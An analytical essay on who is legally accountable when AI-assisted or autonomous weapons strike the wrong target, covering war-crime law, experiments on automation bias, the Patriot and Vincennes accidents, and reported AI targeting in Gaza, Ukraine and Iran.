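The war crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing an attack at them. The war crime of causing disproportionate harm requires knowing that the harm will be clearly excessive. An officer who honestly believed that a bus was a rocket launcher would normally be guilty of neither, whether the mistake came from an analyst or a computer.

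The harder case is recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The words "will occur" make it difficult to convict a reckless commander at the ICC. But in 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. *Risk and Mental Element* (2014), a study of German, American and international law, finds that whether recklessness is enough depends on how each legal system treats risk-taking. The same commander could therefore be guilty in one court but not in another.

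### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Command responsibility looks like the obvious solution, because commanders can be guilty of crimes that they neither ordered nor wanted. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must show that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime;
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
- the commander failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to report it for investigation;
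- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Article 86 of Additional Protocol I (1977) has a similar rule for a breach "committed by a subordinate". Its test of knowledge is narrower, since it covers only superiors who knew of the breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen. Article 87, as the ICRC summarizes it, requires commanders to prevent grave breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress and report them.

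These rules apply only if somebody else has committed a crime. A drone can't commit one because it has no intent or knowledge, so when it hits a bus by mistake, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. Grounding the drone or correcting its software may be the right response, but neither is a punishment. The rules do apply if a person uses the drone to commit a crime, such as an operator who deliberately sends it to attack civilians.

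West gives the best reply, that commanders are responsible for their own choice to use the weapon. She would ask whether they reasonably understood how it works and used it lawfully and for its intended purpose. If they did not "and a war crime ensues", she argues, they are directly or indirectly liable. She is right about the commander's duty, but whether a war crime has occurred is still in doubt. A commander who launches a weapon without understanding it can break the rule on precautions and still lack the intent needed for a conviction.

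Oddly, a commander who carelessly fails to notice that a sergeant is murdering prisoners can be guilty of a war crime, but one who carelessly launches a faulty drone at a crowded road probably isn't.

### State responsibility and military discipline

A state is responsible for a wrongful act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, even if no individual is guilty. West explains that everything a state's armed forces do in an armed conflict is attributable to it, even if they disobeyed instructions. A government therefore could not escape responsibility by showing that a drone had behaved unexpectedly. It would have to stop the violation, offer appropriate guarantees that it would not happen again, and make full reparation.

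There must still have been a breach, and the law of armed conflict does not forbid every attack that kills civilians by mistake. If the army tested the weapon well, checked the area and had good reason to expect only military targets, the government can argue that it broke no rule. West thinks states accept the risk of error when they use systems that work by probabilities, so they must accept responsibility for any indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks that result. But she judges distinction by the information available at launch, so a government could still defend at least some honest mistakes.

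Even when there has been a breach, the victims' families may get nothing. Their government usually makes the claim, and it may have lost the war or have no court to go to.

Military discipline has the lowest threshold for holding someone to account. American military law, for example, punishes service members who neglect their duties, without requiring proof that they intended harm. Superiors can also reprimand officers or remove them from command. Discipline is therefore the most practical response to carelessness, but it leaves the force to judge its own members, often in private. Discipline also has little power over civilian engineers at private companies.

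### A strike on a civilian bus

Suppose an army sends a drone along a road to find and attack rocket launchers mounted on trucks. An operator can watch it and stop it. In tests, two of every hundred vehicles it attacked were civilian. The drone hits a bus and kills twelve passengers, none of whom had any part in the fighting.

The table shows how the rules would probably apply if the ICC had jurisdiction.

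| What people knew | Individual crime at the ICC | Command responsibility | State responsibility | Military discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knew the test figure, and careful checks had shown no civilians on the road | None | None | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| The operator recognized the bus and deliberately let the attack go on | The operator, probably | The commander, if he or she should have known and prevented it, or fails to act on it afterward | Yes | The operator, and anyone who supervised badly |
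| The commander knew that the drone often mistakes buses for launchers, and sent it down a bus route anyway | Doubtful, because the commander took a risk without knowing that a bus would be hit | None for the commander; possibly a superior, if the launch itself was a crime | Very likely | The commander |
| The developer hid test results that revealed this fault, and the commander relied on the false figure | None for the commander; unlikely for the developer | None | Depends on what the army's own tests should have found | Any officers who skipped those tests |
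| The defense ministry knew of earlier strikes on buses and did not warn the unit | Officials, if they knew that more would follow | None, unless somebody's crime caused the strikes | Very likely | Officials who are subject to it |

An operator can be criminally liable for failing to press a button to stop an attack. The ICRC notes that people can be liable for allowing a grave breach to happen, just as someone can kill by withholding food. The prosecution would still have to prove that the operator recognized the bus in time and had a duty to stop the attack. An operator who trusted the drone would have a good defense.

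The developer who hid the test results is probably the person most to blame for the deaths in that version, but the law of war crimes hardly applies to such a person. The developer wanted to sell drones, not to help anyone attack civilians, and the misled commander committed no crime. A national court might convict the developer of fraud or negligent killing. If the developer had disclosed the fault, most of the responsibility would have passed to the army for using the drone anyway.

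Suppose the commander launches 200 of these drones over a month, each attacks one vehicle, and their errors are independent. At the known error rate, they will hit four civilian vehicles on average, and the chance that they hit at least one is about 98 percent. A prosecutor could argue from this that the commander knew civilians would die "in the ordinary course of events".

This argument would probably fail. A court would judge the attack that killed the passengers, and before that launch the commander had good reason to expect a lawful target. If the court treated the whole month as one attack, the commander could point to 196 destroyed launchers, and the harm might not be clearly excessive. Treating the month as one attack would also weaken the law in the way Article 36 feared.

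The result would be different if the commander knew that the bus would be the only vehicle on the road at that hour and that the drone would attack it. An attack on civilians would then be close to certain, and a court could find intent. A criminal conviction depends much more on what the commander knew about this road on this day than on the average error rate.

### How much of this is new

Accidents without a culprit also happen with ordinary weapons. A pilot who carefully checks a bus, honestly mistakes it for a launcher and destroys it has usually not committed a war crime. West therefore thinks the right question is whether AI makes it harder to hold people liable than it already is, and she concludes that it does not.

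She distinguishes a malfunction, which is an unforeseeable hardware failure, from an error, which is an unforeseeable software failure. She argues that a malfunction without human fault is no more a crime in an autonomous weapon than in any other. She accepts that AI raises the risk of software errors, and relies on state responsibility to cover them. But the drone's mistakes in the bus example are foreseeable, since they occur in two attacks out of every hundred, even though nobody can foresee which two. Her distinction therefore doesn't settle what should happen when an army knowingly accepts a certain number of mistakes.

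AI also changes what investigators can find out. After a pilot bombs a bus, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and whether the mistake was honest, and sometimes they will find that it wasn't. When an autonomous drone selects the bus, no person judged whether to attack it, so investigators have to turn to the people who made more general decisions about testing and deployment. The legal standard may be the same, but fewer people are likely to have known anything about the bus.

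No court appears to have decided who is liable when an autonomous weapon selects and attacks the wrong target, although there could have been military proceedings that remain secret. The ICC is unlikely to settle the question soon, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are not members. Even where the court has jurisdiction, Article 53 of the Rome Statute allows the prosecutor to decline a case after weighing the gravity of the crime and the interests of victims, so a single strike might never reach trial.

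National courts are more likely to hear such a case, but their laws differ. According to an older count by the Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on prosecuting international crimes, at least 16 of the ICC's 123 member states at the time had adopted all or many of Article 28's requirements for military commanders. At least 50 others had various provisions for punishing superiors.

### Proposals to close the gap

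The most modest proposal is to require armed forces to keep records that investigators can use. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan wants lawyers, engineers and commanders to sign repeated legal reviews of each system. The system's logs would also link named people or teams to each stage, from collecting data to reviewing an attack. With these records, investigators of the bus strike could find out who accepted the 2 percent error rate and who chose the road.

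Such records would show who approved a decision but not always what that person understood at the time. The investigators may also belong to the force that carried out the attack, and may keep their findings classified. They can also learn little from one strike about whether a weapon is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller make the same point about medicines, since one patient's hallucination does not show that a drug causes too many hallucinations. A duty to investigate should therefore cover all of a weapon's attacks, so that somebody notices if a weapon that was wrong 2 percent of the time in tests is wrong 10 percent of the time in use.

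Another proposal is to make states pay for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault. The 1972 treaty on liability for space objects is a precedent. If a satellite falls on someone's house, the state that launched it must pay, and the owner's government does not have to prove negligence. Simpson and Müller explain that the law can impose strict liability without implying that anyone is to blame. The families of the bus passengers would receive compensation even in the version where everyone had been careful.

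But satellites rarely fall on people, while armies in wartime often destroy property and kill civilians, sometimes lawfully. Governments would have to explain why a family should be paid if an autonomous drone killed their son but not if a shell did. They would also have a reason to claim that a person had chosen the target. A rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of fighting. These serious difficulties count more against relying on compensation alone than against paying it.

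Legislators could also make it a crime for commanders to recklessly use a weapon they do not understand. This would cover the commander who sent the drone down the bus route, and it would correct the odd difference in how the law treats careless supervision of soldiers and careless use of machines. Prosecutors would need to show what a reasonable commander would have known, which depends on training and on honest test results. If the standard were too strict, commanders might avoid a new weapon even when it was safer for civilians than the old one. The states most likely to use these weapons could also refuse to adopt such a law.

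In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A defense minister who had signed such a promise would have to answer publicly for the bus, and might resign. This would give the families a person to hold responsible, though perhaps not the one most at fault. The promise could not support a criminal conviction, because it does not show that the minister intended an attack on civilians. It would probably have the most effect before the attack, since a minister whose career was at stake would have a strong reason to ask how often the drone hits buses.

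## Experiments and past accidents with human supervision of weapons

Most rules on military AI rely on the person who approves or supervises a machine's output to notice when it is wrong. That person may accept a wrong output (automation bias) or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). Researchers have looked for both errors in simulated military tasks, and armed forces have had fatal accidents that resemble each.

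### Experiments with civilians

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant looked at ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and decided from the wings and tail whether they were friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

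Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after getting advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI changed about 20 percent, those with somewhat more changed 25 percent, and those with the most changed 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants also had good reason to listen to it, because in five practice rounds without a time limit they identified only 2.65 aircraft correctly on average, hardly better than guessing. The study is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how often deference causes errors. It is also weak evidence about trained crews, who should be much better at the task and would be deciding under fire.

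*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference in simulated drone strikes. The study tested 135 people in a laboratory and another 423 online. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

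When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. The laboratory group's accuracy fell from 72.1 percent on first answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. The online group's fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than chance.

These figures are alarming, but the task made deference likely. Participants could not look at the symbol again or find out whether earlier answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was worthless. The online group also rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and anyone who believed that had a reason to follow it. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble military procedure. A real crew might be able to check a second sensor or ask another unit. The experiment is most relevant to reviewers who can rely only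 on the program's answer and their own memory.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Later studies with military participants found less deference to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on the aircraft task in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the nine-country study. The main test used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. In these rounds, cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians.

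Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The cadets got 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, and they knew more about AI. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but the cadets had also chosen a military career and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also still students, working at a screen in safety.

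Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials respectively. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. They appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice (516 for the cadets), including those where the advice was wrong. If the advice was right in about half of the 516, cadets "rejected" correct advice almost nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe because they were usually right on their own. The count probably includes cadets whose initial answer was already correct and who had nothing to change.

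*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is a much larger military study. Its summary, quoted by Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting program. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the program, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky calls the work "a single study with clear limitations".

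These experiments are good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a program more than a colleague, but they don't show that soldiers check either one carefully. Suppose officers approved 90 percent of the strikes that colleagues recommended and 85 percent of those that a program recommended, all without opening the files. The lower approval rate would indicate aversion to the program, although nobody had exercised independent judgment. The experiments also can't show what the same people would do at the end of a long shift, with a commander waiting for targets.

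Officer cadets in Australia seem to have mostly ignored AI-style labels when deciding whether to shoot. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed video clips to 54 cadets in August 2024 and to another 27 that September. The cadets controlled a gunsight with a mouse and decided whether to shoot a person who might be a threat. Some clips had correct labels like those of image-recognition software, some had wrong ones and some had none, but this made no significant difference to the decisions. The researchers blurred the second group's clips to make the labels more useful, but the result was the same.

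Relying on their own eyes did not always help the cadets. In one set of clear clips, when a person in military clothing had a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent if the person held a rifle, but only 32 percent if the person held an oddly shaped camera. At that rate, most cadets would have shot the person with the camera. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of the labels. The cadets could also see the person for themselves, which a crew watching symbols on a radar screen cannot do.

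In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, no participant with a robot adviser described following it blindly. Such accounts are weaker evidence than people's choices, because someone may defer to a machine without realizing it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. People deferred most when they had nothing to check the advice against and least when they could see the answer. However, the studies measured deference differently, and the size of the difference is uncertain. An officer reviewing a ranked list of buildings is probably between these two cases, with files to check but little time to read them.

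None of these experiments had people spend weeks reviewing recommendations that were nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people missed more of a system's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a serious problem because a program good enough for an army to use would be right most of the time.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

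US officials cite the Patriot air defense system, among other weapons, when they argue against requiring a person to approve each shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, but they also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly-fire incidents at 18 percent of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.

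In the British case, the screen showed a radar-homing missile flying toward the battery. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defense. Other Patriot crews also saw false threats. Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a battery, said in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that its screens showed ballistic missiles that did not exist and sometimes identified American aircraft as missiles.

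The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, investigated the losses. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy, that this had probably contributed to the losses, and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also criticized the friend-or-foe identification equipment and the lack of any way to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise".

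Training was part of the problem too. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing saying that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Horowitz and Kahn describe a combination of human and machine failures, made worse by a habit of relying on the automated settings.

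The crews accepted what they saw, which fits automation bias, but they had little else to go on. A data link to another radar, or a controller who knew the aircraft's route, could have saved the aircraft, whereas another minute might not have if the operator still saw the same wrong symbol and got no reply. The public findings concern equipment, training and procedures, rather than any particular officer's blame for the deaths.

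### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew rejected that identification.

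The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis did not label the aircraft an airliner, but its recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian type of identification code. Crew members instead reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role in the incident.

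The crew misread data that was largely correct. This is only loosely a case of algorithm aversion, because they do not seem to have seen the right answer and overruled it. It does show that people can make a terrible decision even when a system gives them good information, especially if they already expect an attack. A display that made the rising altitude impossible to miss would probably have helped more than another approval step.

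The Pentagon disciplined no one for the shootdown. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. This outcome is similar to what the proposals for payment without fault would produce.

The presence of people did not guarantee independent judgment in either accident. The remedies would have differed, because Patriot's crews needed information from outside the system, while the crew of the Vincennes needed to understand what their system was already showing them. Both accidents involved air defense, where a crew may have only a minute or two to decide. An army reviewing buildings for a strike the next day has more choice about how long to spend.

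### How much time careful review would take

Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors and approve everything else, the final list will contain 950 targets, of which 50 are wrong.

One person could check the whole list in about five and a half hours at 20 seconds per target, a review time that disputed press reports have attributed to officers in Gaza. At 30 minutes per target, the work would take 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. The table's figures for the share of errors caught are assumptions, because none of the experiments measured how many wrong targets officers catch in a given time.

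| Review | Errors caught | Hours of work | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 100 |
| 20 seconds each | Half | 5.6 | 50 |
| 30 minutes each | Half | 500 | 50 |
| 30 minutes each | Nine in ten | 500 | 10 |
| Two independent reviewers, 30 minutes each | Half by each reviewer | 1,000 | 25 |

More time helps only if reviewers use it to find something the program missed. If longer reviews raised the share of errors caught from 50% to 90%, the extra 494 hours would keep 40 more wrong targets off the list, or about one for every 12 hours of added review. Twelve hours is worth spending to avoid bombing a clinic. But an army that wanted the whole list by the next morning would need dozens of trained reviewers.

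The army could also prioritize checking targets close to civilians. If there were 200 of these, checking each for 30 minutes would take 100 hours. This would work only if the army knew where the civilians were, and the error might be in that information.

A better program would not necessarily make review easier. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewing all 1,000 for 30 minutes each would still take 500 hours. Lyell and Coiera's findings suggest that reviewers might also catch a smaller share of the errors, because they would so rarely find one. There would still be fewer wrong strikes, mostly because the program had improved.

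### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Training** has some support from the West Point comparison, but cadets were not randomly assigned to receive it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. This would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right. Paying attention to test results protects people better only if the results are honest and apply to the conditions in which they use the system.

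**Interface design** can improve or worsen how people respond to AI. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed participants' preference for human intelligence and, according to the summary, made their evaluations more thoughtful. Making officers as willing to approve the program's recommendations as a colleague's would be an improvement if the recommendations were good, but could lead to more wrongful strikes if they were bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs make people question a program's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or took too much effort to follow could increase misplaced trust.

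Designers can also show the program's answer only on request, or make people think before they see it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which these measures reduced excessive trust in AI, but its participants were planning healthy meals. In the simulated drone strikes, participants had to commit to an answer before hearing the robot's, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. Deciding first is probably not enough if people cannot look at the evidence again.

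None of these experiments directly tested the effect of **independent evidence**, for example by giving some reviewers a second sensor and others only the program's output. The Patriot losses are a strong practical argument for providing it. It would have helped less on the Vincennes, whose crew already had data that contradicted their belief.

The experiments did not test a second reviewer either. The last row of the table assumes that each reviewer independently catches half of the errors. If both missed the same errors, 50 wrong targets would remain after 1,000 hours of work.

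These remedies all apply to recommendations that someone sees. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice to make. For example, a reviewer might correctly approve a strike on a weapons store without learning that the program had left out a similar store farther from any houses. In a related failure, people do nothing because the system gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues could not test this because participants in their experiment could change an answer only after receiving advice.

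## Human involvement in AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armed forces have used AI in real attacks in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, under pressures that no experiment can reproduce. Outsiders know much less about these attacks than about the experiments, because the armed forces hold the records. Some information comes from official statements and a few named witnesses, but most of the detail comes from anonymous officers or from inference. A figure from one unnamed officer is much weaker evidence than a fact the armed forces have admitted.

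### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described a program called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said the program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for them in everyone else. Anyone whose score passed a threshold became a potential target, and officers could change the threshold.

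The Israeli military also uses the Gospel, which lists buildings instead of people. The military named the Gospel on its own website in 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2024), so its existence is not in dispute, whereas the claims about Lavender have weaker support. In November 2023, the military also acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", in a statement quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database.

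| Claim | Who makes it | What the Israeli military says |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender rates how likely a person is to be a militant | Anonymous officers; an officer's 2023 presentation describes a similar tool | It is a database, and no AI system predicts who is a terrorist |
| It marked as many as 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | There is no such kill list |
| About 10 percent of them were not militants | Anonymous officers, citing an internal check | Gives no figure |
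| Review of a junior suspect took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer, about his own work | Analysts must examine targets independently |
| A strike on a junior suspect could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Two anonymous officers, who differ on the number | It assesses the expected harm for each target |

The Guardian published the military's full reply as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. A spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the program a few days later, according to UPI (2024).

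Much of this reply describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what people did, so both could be accurate. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the military uses AI to predict who is a militant. In February 2023 the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation is better evidence than the anonymous interviews, because the officer in charge of this work gave it before the war, when nobody had a reason to dispute it.

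The accounts also contradict each other on civilian harm. The officers describe a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for every junior suspect, which is hard to reconcile with judging proportionality attack by attack. If there was such an allowance, people set it. By the officers' account, people also decided to bomb suspects at home and to use unguided bombs for the junior ones. Nobody outside the military can tell how many civilians died because the program was wrong and how many because of these decisions.

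The 10 percent error rate is uncertain. It reportedly comes from a check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would contain 3,700 mistakes, but if the sample was 300, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent. The check measured affiliation with Hamas, which one officer called a vague boundary. Another said the training data had included civil defense workers. A senior officer, B., said the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it ran short of targets. The program was probably wrong more often about those people. The figure of 37,000 was a peak that depended on the threshold, and it does not count people attacked or killed.

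B. said he spent his 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man. More time on that check would not have caught what he called the most common mistake, which was targeting a son, a brother or some other man to whom a suspect had given his phone. B. still defended the program, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument for letting software propose names, but not for approving them without requiring anyone to read the intelligence behind them.

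The officers also disagree about when this happened. According to the investigation, automatic adoption of Lavender's lists was approved about two weeks into the war. Yet one officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior suspects took place only in the first week or two. Attributing any particular number of deaths to the program would therefore be a mistake.

Human Rights Watch has since confirmed one part of the account, that the military uses a tool that alerts operators when a marked person enters a certain place. The officers called this tool "Where's Daddy?". The organization also found data, probably from the military's system for tracking evacuations, that the military had apparently put online by accident. Its population figures matched a census about ten years old. A commander who relied on such data could wrongly conclude that a neighborhood was nearly empty.

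Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the Israeli military used these tools. According to its *Gaza*, the military never answered a letter with detailed questions. Sylvia (2025) notes that the military had still not let outsiders examine the systems.

### Drones that finish an attack alone in Ukraine

In Ukraine the concern is more about the last seconds of a drone attack than about lists of targets. In those seconds, jamming can cut the link between the drone and its operator, and the link can also fail as the drone drops behind trees or a ridge. Terminal guidance allows the drone to complete the attack without a signal. The operator flies the drone by its camera, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. A small onboard computer then looks for the marked pattern in each new image and steers toward it.

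The Pentagon would class such a drone as semi-autonomous, like a homing missile, because the operator has picked out a particular vehicle. The operator can keep judging the attack only while the link works. If the drone loses the link 500 meters from the target and flies at 25 meters per second, it hits 20 seconds after the operator's last chance to stop it. In that time a car at 30 kilometers an hour can travel about 170 meters, enough to bring a family alongside the target. The operator also cannot spare soldiers who start to surrender after the link fails. An artillery shell carries much the same risk, but the drone's risk would be greater if it could follow a marked vehicle for several minutes.

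Terminal guidance can also steer a drone into something that nobody chose. The computer follows a pattern in an image, and if smoke hides the marked truck, it may pick up a similar one nearby. This tracking fault differs from a drone searching an area for any truck of a certain kind when no operator has marked one. There appears to be no publicly verified case of such a search in Ukraine. Proving one would be difficult without the drone's records or the operator's video, and a manufacturer's claim would be weak evidence because the company has a commercial interest in promoting its drones.

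Armies have a practical reason to keep human operators, though better image recognition could remove it. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is fairly good evidence, since developers have little reason to understate what such software can do.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to an Associated Press video on Dailymotion. Iranian state media give a figure of 168. This is the total killed according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), but the number of children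 alone according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

American officials have confirmed little on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information and that humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His command declined to comment when reporters asked in March whether AI played a part in the Minab school strike, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

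Most of what is known comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, whose account appears in Bloomberg reporting carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still classified it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

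Before the war, Central Command fed the old record into Maven, a system made by Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan attacks. Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

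On this account, Maven helped move a false record toward approval, and some people relied on it for a check that nobody had made. No public evidence shows that Maven mistook the school for something else or selected it without human approval. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are worrying, but they don't explain Minab, where the known error was in the record.

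Anonymous sources disagree about what the staff saw. Three told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also quotes sources who blame people. Whether there was a warning matters for preventing another such strike. If there was none, better software might help, and Palantir has reportedly since added a function that rechecks the intelligence. If people ignored a warning, the Pentagon needs a rule that blocks approval until somebody has dealt with the warning.

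Someone who spent a few minutes with a recent satellite image of the bombed Iranian girls' school would have had a good chance of noticing its playground. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. But Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the target. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

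The shortage of time was largely a choice, because the US government decided when to attack and the school could not move. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At half an hour each, 25 people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in two and a half working days. A planned strike on a building allows time for human approval, unlike defence against an incoming missile, where people are arguably too slow to approve each shot.

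A United Nations fact-finding mission of independent experts reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the United States knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. It also found that the Americans had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, which is a different explanation from an outdated classification. The mission's findings are not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Recklessness also might not be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court.

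The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd. Central Command denies carrying out that strike, and reports of the mission's findings do not link it to AI. The accounts of Minab also do not explain how Israeli forces chose their own targets in Iran.

The Pentagon's investigation of the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for months, but officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

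### Comparing the three

| | Gaza: Lavender | Ukraine: terminal guidance | Iran: the school in Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target | Officers, from people the program had marked | The drone's operator | Central Command, from a list that Maven helped prepare |
| What the reviewer saw | Reportedly little beyond confirmation that the target was a man | Live video of the target | An outdated record, and perhaps warnings about its age |
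| Time for review | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | As long as the operator can keep the target in view; none once the link fails | Unknown for the school; minutes for list work that once took hours |
| Who has answered for errors | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | No known case | Nobody publicly; a UN finding against the United States |
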